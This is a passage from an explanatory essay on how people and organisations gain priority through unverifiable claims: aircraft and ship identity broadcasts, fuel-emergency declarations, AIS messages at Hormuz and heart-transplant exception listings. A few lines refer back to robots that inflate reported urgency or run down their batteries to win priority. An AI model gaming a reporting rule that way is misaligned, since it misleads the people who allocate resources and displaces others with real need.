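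China had earlier made a similar accusation against the United States. In 2020, China's foreign ministry said US military planes had posed as civilian aircraft at least 100 times that year, Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The figure comes from a government with an interest in the dispute.

The Chinese drone gave a false identity, but nothing in the Reuters account suggests that its positions were false. The analysts treated its flight paths as real and used them to work out what it was doing. Under a rule like Part 108, another drone would still have given way in the right place, since priority depends on an aircraft's position rather than whose it is. False identities would matter much more under a rule that gave priority to medical or police flights.

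In early March 2025, planes approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received warnings about traffic that wasn't there. The warnings came from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is separate from ADS-B. TCAS is itself a default rule, because when it predicts a collision it gives the pilot an instruction, such as to climb or descend. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) report in a letter to two cabinet secretaries that TCAS issued ten false instructions to commercial and Coast Guard aircraft, and that three aircraft broke off their landings. About a month earlier, 67 people had died in a mid-air collision near the same airport.

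According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for certain frequencies and with filters, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without the required notice. FlightGlobal reported that the acting head of the FAA also confirmed at a Senate hearing that the Navy had used the same frequency band as TCAS, despite an FAA warning. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

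The interference appears to have been accidental rather than an attempt to gain priority by inventing an aircraft, but it shows that a transmitter on the ground can make crews give way to aircraft that aren't there. The pilots had good reason to respond, because waiting to find out whether a warning is real may leave too little time to avoid a collision. The FAA identified the source only afterwards.

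### Emergency calls that win landing priority

Pilots can also gain priority by declaring an emergency. The crew's word is enough to move a plane ahead of others waiting to land. But controllers know which flight made the call, and investigators can measure the fuel left in its tanks after it lands.

The European rule in force in 2012, quoted in Fear of Landing's *In Defence Of Ryanair’s Safety Record*, also required a captain to declare an emergency if the plane would land at the nearest suitable airport with less than its final reserve. For a jet, that reserve is about 30 minutes of fuel. Without this obligation, the prospect of an investigation could discourage honest crews from calling for help. The rule relies on a forecast, and a plane that lands quickly because it was given priority may have more fuel left than the crew expected, so landing with more than the reserve doesn't prove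 that the declaration was false.

On 26 July 2012, thunderstorms over Madrid forced several flights to divert to Valencia. Four of them, including three Ryanair planes from London Stansted, Stockholm Skavsta and Palma de Mallorca, requested emergency landings because they were short of fuel. Their requests gave them priority in the landing queue, according to Expatica, and all three Ryanair planes landed safely.

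The Irish Aviation Authority, which regulates Ryanair, published its findings in September. AIN's *Ireland Clears Ryanair after Unsafe Fueling Probe* (2012) reports that all three planes had left with more fuel than their flight plans required and had reached Madrid with more than the required minimum, and that their crews had decided to divert early enough. But the authority warned that diverting with fuel close to the minimum was likely to be difficult for crews in those conditions. It recommended that Ryanair review its fuel policy, according to Travel Weekly's *Ryanair hails safety report but told to review fuel policy*.

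Spanish accident investigators examined the same flights along with a 2010 incident in which a Ryanair plane declared an emergency and landed at Valencia with less than its final reserve of fuel. They too found that the airline complied with the law, but they were more critical of its policy. Travel Weekly's *Ryanair probe prompts call for aircraft fuel levels review* reports that Ryanair loaded as little fuel as the rules allowed and left nothing for contingencies. This saved money and gave it an advantage over airlines that carried more.

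The findings suggest the problem was how much fuel the planes carried, not what the crews reported. As with the robots whose owner let their batteries run low, the shortage was real but partly the owner's choice. The motive was different, since Ryanair was saving on fuel and there is no evidence that it wanted priority. But an airline that carries little spare fuel will need priority more often in bad weather, which delays the planes it overtakes.

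The Spanish investigators looked beyond whether each declaration was true and examined how airlines decide how much fuel to load. They warned that competition was pushing other airlines towards the same policy, so several planes could arrive at one airport and declare fuel emergencies at the same time. Priority would then help little, because a runway can take only one of them at a time. They recommended that aviation authorities establish the typical delays at each airport, so that airlines would know how much extra fuel to carry.

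## Ships that describe themselves by radio

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is the ship equivalent of the ADS-B broadcasts that aircraft send. It repeatedly transmits a ship's identity, position and plans by radio, and merchant ships over 300 gross tonnes on international voyages have had to carry it since December 2004. Other ships use the messages to avoid collisions, coastguards use them to monitor traffic, and tracking websites publish them.

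The table groups the main fields by origin. The grouping follows *Training and Technology Onboard Ship* (Bailey, Ellis and Sampson, 2008), except for navigational status, which follows the US Coast Guard guidance in Professional Mariner's *Coast Guard*.

| Origin | Fields |
|---|---|
| A technician enters them at installation | Name, identity numbers, call sign, dimensions, type of ship |
| Sensors update them automatically | Position, course, speed, heading, rate of turn |
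| The crew enters them by hand | Navigational status, draught, destination, estimated arrival time |

### A status that gives right of way

The international collision rules require most vessels to keep clear of one that is "not under command", meaning that something exceptional, such as an engine failure, stops it from manoeuvring normally. They give the same protection to a vessel that is "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre" by its work, such as a dredger or a cable layer. Both must show their status with lights at night and shapes by day. AIS also carries the status as a numbered code, which the crew sets manually, as Kontas explains in *What is the significance of the AIS Navigational Status Values?* A crew in a hurry could select "not under command" and hope that other ships turn out of its way.

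Crews make mistakes in their AIS entries. For a week in each of three years, coastguards at Dover compared ships' AIS data with what the crews told them by radio. Bailey and colleagues report that the two differed for 10.4% of ships in 2004, 7.9% in 2005 and 3.5% in 2007, mostly in the destination or draught. The real improvement may have been smaller, because by 2007 the coastguards had lost interest in minor errors and had started reading out the AIS figures for crews to confirm. Other sources give much higher error rates. The US Coast Guard found that half of American towing vessels were transmitting incorrect data, according to Professional Mariner, and *Can We Trust the AIS Destination Port Information for Bulk Ships?* found faults in nearly 40% of the destinations that bulk carriers reported.

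None of these sources gives an error rate for navigational status alone or reports a crew misstating it to gain right of way. The Dover comparison could easily have missed such a case, since a crew that lied on AIS could tell the coastguard the same lie. Still, the incentive looks weak. A false status usually saves a ship only a small change of course, and nearby crews can see that the required lights are missing or, on radar, that the vessel is manoeuvring normally. Forgetfulness is a more likely cause of wrong entries. The Coast Guard guidance mentions moored vessels that still transmit as if under way, which uses up radio capacity and gains them no priority.

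### "CHINA OWNER" in the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026, crews had much more to gain from the destination field. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iran said it was targeting only ships linked to those two countries, according to Lloyd's List's *More Chinese-linked vessels broadcast identity to transit Hormuz, but tankers stay away*. This policy resembled a default rule that ranks ships by affiliation, except that ships with the wrong affiliation risked a missile strike instead of a delay. A very large tanker sailing from the strait to China could also earn about $500,000 a day, Fortune (2026) reported.

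The destination field normally shows a ship's next port, but crews began using it to state who owned or staffed the ship. On 5 March, the bulk carrier Iron Maiden changed its entry from "For Orders" to "CHINA OWNER" while crossing the Strait of Hormuz, according to Bloomberg's *Bulk Carrier Claiming to Be Chinese Passes Through Hormuz Strait* (2026). AFP's *Ships brandish China-links to weave through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the Iron Maiden and another ship removed their messages after leaving the strait. Other ships claimed Turkish owners or crews, and one called itself "Muslim".

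The Associated Press article *Ships ID themselves as Chinese around Strait of Hormuz to avoid attacks* quotes a shipping analyst who thought crews identified their ships this way mainly to reduce the risk of attack, not to get permission to pass. She added that nobody strictly verifies the field in real time.

The practice spread to other nationalities. Longo and Khan (2026), in *The List*, examined just over 900 crossings and found that 120 ships used the field to declare a nationality. Of these, 79 claimed a link to China, 23 to India and 10 to France. None of the 184 crossings by Iranian-flagged ships included such a message, presumably because the flag was enough. The table compares the main counts of Chinese claims.

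| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, citing the Financial Times | Week to 7 March | Ships that signalled a Chinese owner or crew | At least 10 |
| Lloyd's List | 1–8 March | China-linked ships that crossed the strait | 6 |
| AFP | Week to 9 March | Ships in the Gulf or the strait with Chinese or similar messages | About 30 |
| Associated Press | 28 February to 12 March | Ships that changed their destination to a message such as "CHINA OWNER" | At least 8 |
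| Longo and Khan | From 28 February into April | Crossings with a claimed link to China | 79 |

The Financial Times, AFP and Associated Press all used data from the tracking site MarineTraffic, so their figures probably differ because they counted different things. AFP, for instance, included stationary ships that showed the message for only a few minutes.

### Why the message loses value as it spreads

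Any crew can type "CHINA OWNER" for free and without proof, so the message is what game theorists call cheap talk. Suppose 100 ships want to cross and 10 of them really have Chinese owners. If only those 10 send the message, it identifies them. If 20 other ships copy it, only a third of the messages are true. If all 100 send it, a tenth are true, and an observer learns nothing from it. Each false claim does little damage by itself, so no crew has much reason to hold back, but together the false claims remove the protection of the ships that told the truth.

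The message could still deter an attacker when most claims are false, because hitting one genuine Chinese ship might damage the attacker's relations with an important ally. But this deterrent effect would also make the message more tempting for other ships to copy.

Copying seems to have been limited in the first weeks. Lloyd's List traced several of the claims to real Chinese owners or management companies, and found no ship making the claim without a verifiable connection to China, despite rumours in the market. Its next report, *China-linked Hormuz transits retreat to shipping’s opaque fringes*, describes two claims that may be true but that outsiders can't verify. The bulk carrier Bailian Star claimed a Chinese crew and owner, but its registered owner is a Marshall Islands company whose owners aren't publicly known. The tanker Skywave, which is under US sanctions, also claimed a Chinese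 owner, but shipping databases list no owner.

Most of the eight ships that the Associated Press identified were not registered in China, but they could still have Chinese owners, because shipowners often register their ships in another country.

Even a true claim may not describe what the attacker cares about. Chinese leasing companies nominally own many ships that foreign companies control. During earlier attacks in the Red Sea by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, some crews also declared Chinese links, and one container ship broadcast "Vsl no link Israel", according to Freight News' *Vessels use message distortion to avoid detection*. Lloyd's List reports that the Houthis nevertheless attacked Chinese-owned ships leased by foreign container lines. A crew on one of those ships could have truthfully typed "CHINA OWNER" and still been a target.

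### Documents, codes and inspections

In mid-March, several ships left the Gulf by an unusual route between two Iranian islands. A risk consultant quoted in *Ship Tracking Suggests Iran May Be Verifying Ships Before Allowing Hormuz Exit* (Morgan, 2026) suggested that Iran was checking the ships' ownership, destination and cargo there. Such checks would give Iran better evidence than the ships' radio messages.

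By late March the procedure was clearer. Lloyd's List's *Tehran’s ‘toll booth’ system is now controlling Hormuz traffic* describes it as follows:

1. The ship's operator contacts an intermediary with links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force that controls the strait.
2. The operator submits the ship's identity number, chain of ownership, cargo manifest, destination and full crew list.
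3. The IRGC screens the documents and, if it approves the ship, issues a clearance code and a route.
4. As the ship approaches, Iranian forces ask for the code by radio and send a pilot boat to escort it.

An operator can forge documents, but that takes more effort than typing a message. The code also lets Iranian forces match the ship in front of them to an approved file. Reuters' *Iran is consolidating control of Hormuz with island checkpoints, diplomatic deals* (2026) reported in May that the IRGC took about a week to review a ship's affiliation and sometimes also wanted to inspect the ship. Ships linked to Russia and China got priority, followed by those of other countries with close ties to Iran. Some ships not covered by government agreements paid $150,000 or more.

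Crews kept sending nationality messages after the checks began. Longo and Khan, who work for companies that analyse ship-tracking data, argue that by mid-April the destination field had become a kind of application form, and that ships with clear messages moved more easily than those with confusing ones. They give a handful of examples, but the messages may not have made the difference. If Iran already had a ship's documents, a well-organised operator might have got approval because of its paperwork and also happened to send a clear message.

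One example is the tanker Agios Fanourios I, which crossed the strait in April while broadcasting a plain description of its route from Iraq to Vietnam. To leave the Gulf in May, it needed a deal overseen by Iraq's prime minister, according to Reuters. IRGC speedboats still stopped it because of a mistaken report of smuggled cargo, and the crossing took two days instead of the usual five hours. The US Navy, which was running its own blockade outside the strait, then held the ship for six more days.

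The clearest reports of ships making false claims to get through Hormuz involve other kinds of message. In March, a ship crossed under the identity of the Jamal, a gas tanker that had gone to the scrapyard the year before. An analyst quoted by The National (2026) called it the first known use of such an identity specifically to get through the strait. *Growing Ship Traffic Signals Acceptance of Iran's Hormuz Toll Scheme* (LaRocco, 2026) reports that by December some ships were signalling involvement in Iranian trade and then heading for places such as Saudi Arabia. It doesn't report how many did so, or whether the signals fooled Iran.

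In May, 67% of the ships that crossed with no involvement in Iranian trade switched off their AIS and sent nothing, according to Lloyd's List's *Non-Iranian Gulf traders increasingly rely on dark transits*.

### Attacks on ships that made the claim

At least two ships that broadcast a Chinese link suffered damage, and the claim seems to have been true in both cases.

The first was the container ship Source Blessing, on 12 March. It had a Chinese owner and had broadcast "China Owner". Lloyd's List reports that falling debris hit the ship as it sailed towards Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates, and that the shipping line Hapag-Lloyd denied the ship had been directly attacked. According to the naval advisory from JMIC (2026), a maritime security centre, an unknown projectile struck the ship while it was at anchor. Neither account shows that anyone aimed at the ship, and it wasn't crossing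 the strait.

In the second, more serious case, an attack on 4 May set fire to the deck of a Chinese-owned tanker off the Emirati port of Al Jeer. The ship was marked "CHINA OWNER & CREW", according to Caixin Global (2026). Maritime security sources believed it was the JV Innovation, and *Chinese oil tanker hit in reportedly first attack since Hormuz crisis* gives that ship's AIS destination as "CHINA OWNER.CREW". China's foreign ministry confirmed that Chinese nationals were aboard. It remained unclear who had attacked the ship or whether the attack was intentional.

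These two cases show that the message didn't guarantee safety, but not whether it reduced the risk. Finding out would require comparing attack rates for similar ships with and without the message, which the published counts don't include. Many ships that sent the message crossed safely, but so did some that had switched off their transponders.

Official clearance did not guarantee safe passage either. Longo and Khan report that on 18 April, Iranian gunboats fired on the tanker Front Gander although its master had permission to cross. They suggest that the officials who granted clearance and the forces on the water were no longer working from the same list. If so, the ship's report was accurate and Iran had checked it, but the result never reached the gunboats.

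### False positions

Sensors supply a ship's position, but operators can falsify that too. They usually do this to hide where a ship has been or what it carries, rather than to get ahead of other ships. One of the largest known cases involves Khor al Zubair, a port in Iraq. Lloyd's List's *Origin unknown* found that nearly 400 tanker voyages there in the first five months of 2025 were probably fake, and identified 92 ships suspected of falsely broadcasting positions in the port.

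The motive was to pass off Iranian cargo, which is under US sanctions, as Iraqi. According to IUMI's *Stats Snacks*, published by an association of marine insurers, the share of the port's reported traffic that was fake later rose from 45% to 57%. An insurer that screens ships by their AIS records can therefore no longer accept a recorded port call as evidence that a ship was there, and an honest operator that loaded Iraqi oil has lost an easy way to prove it.

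In its guidance for the strait, the shipping association BIMCO warns that attackers have also placed false AIS signals near a ship's path to make it change course or speed. It advises crews to give priority to sight and radar. As with false aircraft signals, changing the right-of-way rules would not deter the senders.

### Checking a broadcast against other evidence

Some false positions are easy to recognise because they are impossible. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes ships that appeared to cross Antarctica and circle in the Utah desert. An impossible track doesn't prove deception, though, since a faulty transmitter or interference from a third party can also produce one.

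Records can expose a false identity. In November 2026, a supposed Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan appeared on tracking sites and seemed to sail past the US blockade. Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the tanker had no record of any earlier voyage and no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship normally keeps for its working life. Analysts concluded that the position was very likely false and that the ship might not exist. Some thought Iran was showing that it could make traffic harder to monitor.

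Detecting a false AIS report that gives a plausible position and a real ship's identity requires independent observation. Coastguards can compare AIS with radar, as the Dover station does by displaying both on one screen. Farther from shore, analysts can compare it with satellite images. If the image shows empty water at the broadcast position, or a ship of the wrong size, the report is false. In October 2026 the data company Kpler and the satellite operator Airbus announced a system that will make this comparison, starting with the Strait of Hormuz, and is also meant to find ships that broadcast nothing, according to The Maritime Executive's *Kpler and Airbus Link Up with New Ship Surveillance System* (2026).

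Better detection can endanger ships in a war zone, because a record that helps an insurer catch a sanctions evader could also help an attacker choose a target. Many of the ships that hide their identity and position in the strait do so to avoid attack, and The Maritime Executive reports that about 25 sailors have been killed there since the war began.

Satellites and radar can confirm a ship's position, size and heading, but not its owner or its crew's nationality. They would have exposed the false calls at Khor al Zubair, but Iran had to ask for the ownership papers and the crew list to check "CHINA OWNER".

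## Transplant waiting lists and medical triage

Like the ship operators at Hormuz, US hospitals seeking donor hearts submit documents to get priority. The hospitals write these documents themselves. The private state is how soon a patient will die without a transplant, which the hospital treating the patient can usually judge best.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US allocation rules, has sorted adult heart patients into six statuses since October 2018, with Status 1 the most urgent. A patient's status depends mostly on their treatment, but hospitals usually also have to submit measurements showing that the heart is failing. The examples below come from patient slides on MyLVAD, a website about heart pumps, and from *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy* (Khazanie and Drazner, 2019).

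| Status | Treatments that can qualify a patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body |
| 2 | A balloon pump in the aorta, or another temporary pump inserted through a blood vessel |
| 3 | Several drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, or a high dose of one, with continuous monitoring |
| 4 | A long-term implanted pump that lets the patient go home, or the same kind of drugs without continuous monitoring |

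The idea is that patients closer to death need more intensive treatment, but doctors choose the treatment, and they can reasonably disagree. Khazanie and Drazner describe a patient with low blood pressure and a weak heartbeat. Some doctors would insert a balloon pump, which puts the patient in status 2, while others would start with drugs, which means status 3. US rules for livers and lungs rely more on laboratory and test results. When OPTN designed the heart rules, the data were thought to be too limited for a score based on such results.

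### Competition between hospitals before 1999

Before 1999, the top category covered any patient on mechanical support or in intensive care, with no time limit. In 1999, a stricter rule limited it to patients expected to live less than a month, and hospitals had to confirm this every 7 or 14 days.

In *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* (2004), Peter Ubel and colleagues used the change to look for exaggeration, reasoning that a hospital with rivals has more reason to exaggerate how urgent its patients' cases are. In waiting-list data from 1995 to 2000, hospitals facing more competition put more of their patients in the most urgent category before the change, but the link was not statistically significant afterwards. According to *New Policy Curbs Exaggeration of Heart Transplant Urgency*, the earlier link held after adjusting for blood type,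 age, sex and how quickly patients received transplants.

The link's disappearance after the listing rules changed suggests that hospitals had been exaggerating. If hospitals in competitive cities had simply attracted sicker patients, the link would probably have remained, because a rule change wouldn't make those patients healthier. The evidence is limited, since the data cover at most two years under the new rule and the category itself had changed. The study also can't separate inflated descriptions from unneeded stays in intensive care. Ubel thought that doctors who suspected a rival of exaggerating might feel they had to do the same, and the two robots at the hospital door both ended up reporting 10 in this way.

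Until March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked higher on the US liver transplant waiting list. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, linked competition between hospitals to placing patients in intensive care to raise their rank. But the hospitals mostly moved their sickest patients up, so the order of the list hardly changed. If every hospital exaggerates in proportion to real need, the ranking stays the same and the main harm is wasted intensive care.

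### Treatment chosen to earn rank

The 1999 rule did not end the problem for hearts. Under later criteria, a patient could reach the top category with two intravenous drugs and a catheter left in the heart to monitor it, and catheter use rose. A clinician quoted in a 2016 blog post, *gaming waiting list for heart transplant*, objected that doctors had a reason to overstate how ill their patients were, and thought it worse that they had a reason to use treatments with serious complications. Damage to blood vessels from these catheters had itself become a common reason for requesting top priority. Parker and colleagues also concluded that some hospitals were overtreating patients to improve their chances of a transplant, according to Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study*.

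The 2018 rules moved the reward from catheters to temporary pumps. The table, based on *Use of mechanical circulatory support and survival*, shows the support heart recipients had before transplants performed between 2015 and 2021.

| Support before transplant | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump | 7% | 28% |
| ECMO | 1% | 5% |
| Impella, a small temporary pump | 1% | 5% |
| Other temporary pump for the left side of the heart | 3% | 7% |
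| Long-term implanted pump for the left side of the heart | 49% | 30% |

University of Michigan's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?* quotes the cardiologist Jessica Golbus, who found that the use of some pumps rose up to fivefold and said this "may reflect gaming of the system". Doctors almost certainly responded to the rules, but the figures don't show that the pumps were unnecessary. Stable patients with long-term pumps had lost priority, so a temporary pump and an early transplant may have become better for some of them.

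*Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), a briefing to OPTN's board, gives stronger evidence that the ranking had gone wrong. It reports that patients with balloon pumps died on the waiting list at rates closer to those of status 3 than of status 2. Commenters on the rules in 2016 had predicted that hospitals would use balloon pumps to raise patients' rank, because the pumps are easier to insert than other devices. OPTN's ethics committee warned in 2018 that doctors could raise a patient's priority with more advanced treatment "even in the absence of true medical necessity".

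None of this requires a false statement, and neither did letting a robot's battery run down. The waste is worse here because the patient bears the risk of the procedure.

OPTN responded by requiring hospitals to show that drugs had failed before a patient with a pump could qualify for status 2, except in emergencies. The heart committee applied this requirement to balloon pumps and other pumps inserted through a blood vessel. It exempted surgically implanted devices, reasoning that no hospital would put a patient through such major surgery to raise their rank. Of 2,206 past listings with a balloon pump, between 65% and 83% would have failed the new test, depending on which records the analysts used. That range probably overstates the effect, because hospitals had no reason under the old rule to try drugs first or to record that they had, and many will now do so.

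### Patients listed by exception

A hospital can also request a higher status than its patient's treatment qualifies for, by arguing that the patient is as urgent as others at that status. OPTN expected the six statuses to reduce the need for such exceptions, but exceptions became more common. *Increase in Exception and Extension Requests for Higher-Urgency Patients* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) compared equal periods before and after the change. The share of patients listed by exception rose from 1.7% to 13.8%, and the share of transplants that went to patients with exceptions rose from 7.2% to 33.8%. The team's full paper, *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (2023), covers a different group of patients, so its figures differ: 3.4% to 17.8% for listings and 10.0% to 32.3% for transplants.

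The growth reached status 1, the top of the list. Narang, Cascino and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Status 1 Exception Practices and Candidate Outcomes*, studied 2,123 patients listed at status 1 between October 2018 and July 2024. Over that time, status 1 grew from 7.1% to 14.4% of all listings, and status 1 exceptions grew from 2.3% to 9.8%. Exceptions account for the whole increase, since by subtraction the share who met the standard criteria was 4.8% at the start and 4.6% at the end.

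Several teams have checked whether patients with exceptions are as ill as others at the same status. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which the two groups died while waiting. In most of the studies, the rate also includes patients who became too ill for a transplant. A ratio of 0.5 means patients with exceptions had half the rate of the others.

| Study | Listing period | Status 1 | Status 2 |
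|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | October 2018 – December 2021 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Golbus and colleagues | October 2018 – September 2021 | 0.60 | No clear difference |
| Coemans and colleagues | November 2018 – December 2022 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Narang and colleagues | October 2018 – July 2024 | 0.69 | Not studied |

*Association of High-Priority Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality Among Heart Transplant Candidates* (Johnson, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) reports the lowest figures, with an overall ratio of 0.55. The longer studies found smaller gaps, so "about half the mortality" is probably too strong as a general description. Golbus and colleagues found that the gap at status 1 was no longer significant after they adjusted for patients' medical details. This may only mean that the patients with exceptions had less severe disease to begin with, so it doesn't make the exceptions look better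 justified.

Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Patients with status 2 exceptions died at 7.8 times the rate of patients at status 6, the least urgent status. The corresponding figures were 10.2 times for standard status 2 patients and 2.6 times for standard status 3 patients. On these figures, status 2 is the right place for the average exception, even though patients with exceptions are somewhat less ill than standard status 2 patients.

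Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, used a 50-point score that predicts the risk of death mostly from blood tests. At status 2, 41% of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 19% of patients without exceptions. At status 1 the figures were 33% and 2%, but that comparison is less fair because the score adds points for ECMO, which is also the usual way to qualify for status 1. Standard patients therefore score highly partly because of how they qualified. Balloon pumps don't add points, so the status 2 comparison is more convincing.

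### The doctors' reply

The cardiologists Khazanie and Drazner object to the word "gaming". They argue that a doctor's first duty is to their own patient, which includes helping that patient get a heart quickly. A doctor who reads the rules strictly while others read them generously puts their own patients at a disadvantage. But Khazanie and Drazner don't deny that hospitals also benefit, since transplant numbers bring prestige, income and favourable insurance contracts, and they find the term "patient advocacy" just as inadequate.

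The data support part of this defence. At statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions are sicker than the others. Coemans and colleagues found that they died at about 1.6 times the rate of standard patients at the same status, and Fatma and colleagues found that they had higher risk scores. The standard criteria miss these patients for different reasons. Some have conditions such as congenital heart disease or a stiffened heart muscle, where the usual measurements and scores predict risk badly. Others have a leaking heart valve that rules out a temporary pump, so they can't qualify through treatment however ill they are.

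Another group isn't especially close to death but has trouble finding a suitable heart. Patients wait longer if they have blood group O, are very large, or have immune systems that would reject most donor hearts. A doctor may be able to help them only by requesting an exception, and the request has to describe the problem as urgency. Fatma and colleagues would give such patients separate points for being hard to match. Doctors would then have less reason to exaggerate urgency, and their claims of urgency would be more informative.

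### Reviews that arrive after the transplant

A review board must approve each exception, and OPTN's *Review boards* shows that each region's requests go to a board in another region. This keeps hospitals from judging requests from their competitors for the same hearts. But the patient moves up the waiting list as soon as the hospital submits the request, before the board reviews it.

*High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 33,000 requests for 11,508 patients. Requests took a median of three days to reach the board, and 26.1% of the patients had received a heart by then. If the board's decision took three more days, the share would be about 43%. The boards approved 96.9% of requests. Of the 913 patients who had a request refused, 174 had received a transplant before the board got the request. Most of those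 transplanted at status 1 would otherwise have been in status 2, but half of those transplanted at status 2 would have been in status 4, and more than a quarter in status 6.

Ahn and colleagues calculate that 163 of these transplants bypassed 11,374 other patients. The 11,374 figure makes the harm sound worse than it was, because each heart could have gone to only one of the roughly 70 patients it bypassed. Within six weeks, 34% of the bypassed patients had received another heart, and 1.4% had died or become too ill for a transplant.

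In Ben-Porath and colleagues' rule, the designer checks the highest claim before handing over the good, so a false claim wins nothing. Here the board checks every claim, but the check can come after the transplant, when it is too late to take back the heart. A late check can still deter false claims if a penalty follows. OPTN's policy is to report hospitals that transplant patients whose exceptions the board refuses, but Ahn and colleagues found no public data on whether any of the 174 cases led to an investigation or a sanction. Across hospitals, the share of patients listed with an exception ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 26%. Small hospitals can have extreme percentages by chance, but differences in practice probably explain much of the range.

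Ahn and colleagues want boards to decide before a patient moves up. They answer the objection that some patients would die during the review by noting that only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill before their requests arrived. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because those patients already had the higher status and many got a heart within days. With review beforehand, they would wait at a lower status. The US liver system, which set up a national board with review beforehand in 2019, is a better test. Ahn and colleagues report that decisions there became faster and approvals rarer, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients.

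In July 2025, exceptions made up more than 60% of status 1 assignments and more than half of status 2 assignments, according to OPTN (2025). OPTN's heart committee discussed a national board, reviewing exceptions in advance, and an urgency score like the one for livers. That December, the agenda in OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025) still listed the reform of exceptions under project planning. An urgency score would remove many of the current rewards for choosing a particular treatment, but some would remain if the score still added points for ECMO.

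### Falsified records in Germany

Germany ranks patients waiting for a liver mainly by a score based on blood tests, and being on dialysis raises the score. In cases that came to light in 2012, doctors at Göttingen's university hospital reported dialysis that had not taken place. Investigators also found manipulated records at several other hospitals.

Prosecutors charged the former head of transplant surgery at Göttingen with attempted manslaughter, arguing that patients overtaken by his own could have died as a result. The regional court acquitted him in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. The courts were not convinced that he had accepted the deaths of other patients, and falsifying the data was not a specific offence at the time of the transplants. Parliament made it a specific offence in 2013, punishable by up to two years in prison. Doctors from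 several specialties must now decide together whether to list a patient, and a commission audits every transplant programme at least every three years.

These checks suit false claims of dialysis, because an auditor can compare the claim with the dialysis unit's records and a second doctor has to go along with any lie. They would do much less about the use of balloon pumps in the United States, because those records are accurate and the dispute is over whether the patient needed the pump. Audits every few years can also leave a false entry undiscovered for a long time, so much of their deterrent effect depends on the penalty.

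People who call an ambulance or wait in an emergency department also describe their own symptoms and may gain by exaggerating them. The transplant evidence can't show how often they exaggerate. A transplant hospital knows the ranking rules in detail and uses them every week, while a caller may never have needed an ambulance before. A nurse or paramedic can also measure a patient's pulse and breathing within minutes of hearing the claim.

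### A lottery for the middle group

When checks are weak, a planner can also reduce the benefit of exaggerating. In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, Li and Qiu (2026) analyse applicants who can inflate the evidence of their merit or need, but only with effort, such as preparing misleading documents. The planner counts this wasted effort as a loss. Their examples are public housing, research grants and government contracts, not organs.

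Suppose 100 applicants have true need scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and there are 50 places. A place is worth 20 units to each applicant, and each point of score inflation reduces the applicant's payoff by 1 unit. Assume that no applicant can shift the cutoff alone, as in a very large pool.

Under strict ranking, the 50 applicants with the highest scores get places. A cutoff of 50 can't last, because applicants a few points below would inflate their scores to get over it. The cutoff rises to 70, where an applicant with a true score of 50 would use up 20 units inflating it to get a place worth 20, and anyone with a lower true score would use up more than the place is worth. The 50 neediest applicants still get the places, but the 20 with true scores between 50 and 70 have to inflate them by an average of 10 points to keep the places they deserve, which wastes 200 units.

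Now suppose the planner guarantees a place to everyone who scores above 60 and refuses everyone below 40. Between those scores, each additional point raises the chance of a place by 5 percentage points. Exaggerating by one point then brings an expected gain of 5% × 20 = 1 unit, which equals the loss from exaggerating, so nobody benefits overall. The 40 applicants above 60 get places, and the other 10 places go to half of the 20 applicants in the middle.

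The planner could also use a narrower lottery, in which an applicant's chance of a place rises from zero at a score of 42.5 to 50% at 52.5 and 100% at 62.5.

| | Strict ranking | Narrow lottery | Wide lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true need of those who get a place | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.7 |
| Total cost of exaggeration | 200 | 50 | 0 |

The narrow lottery removes three-quarters of the waste for a very small loss of accuracy. Widening it removes the rest, but the additional loss of accuracy is about twice as large. Li and Qiu prove that the best rule always includes some lottery around the cutoff if the planner gives any weight to applicants' welfare, the number of places grows with the number of applicants, and the pool is large enough. When a very large number of applicants compete for a single prize, the wasteful competition is among those near the top, so the lottery should be held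 there instead.

Giving everyone in the middle group the same chance would not work as well. A flat 50% between 40 and 60 would create a jump worth 10 units at each end, and applicants just below either line would exaggerate to cross it. The odds have to rise with the score, but no faster than what applicants lose by exaggerating. If they lose nothing, as with the robots at the hospital door, the odds can't rise at all.

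Strict ranking does fairly well in this example because exaggerating is equally hard for everyone, so the neediest applicants still win. If some applicants can inflate their scores more easily than others, strict ranking also picks the wrong people. Li and Qiu leave open whether a lottery is still the best rule in that case. The question probably matters for heart transplants, since hospitals differ so much in how often they request exceptions.

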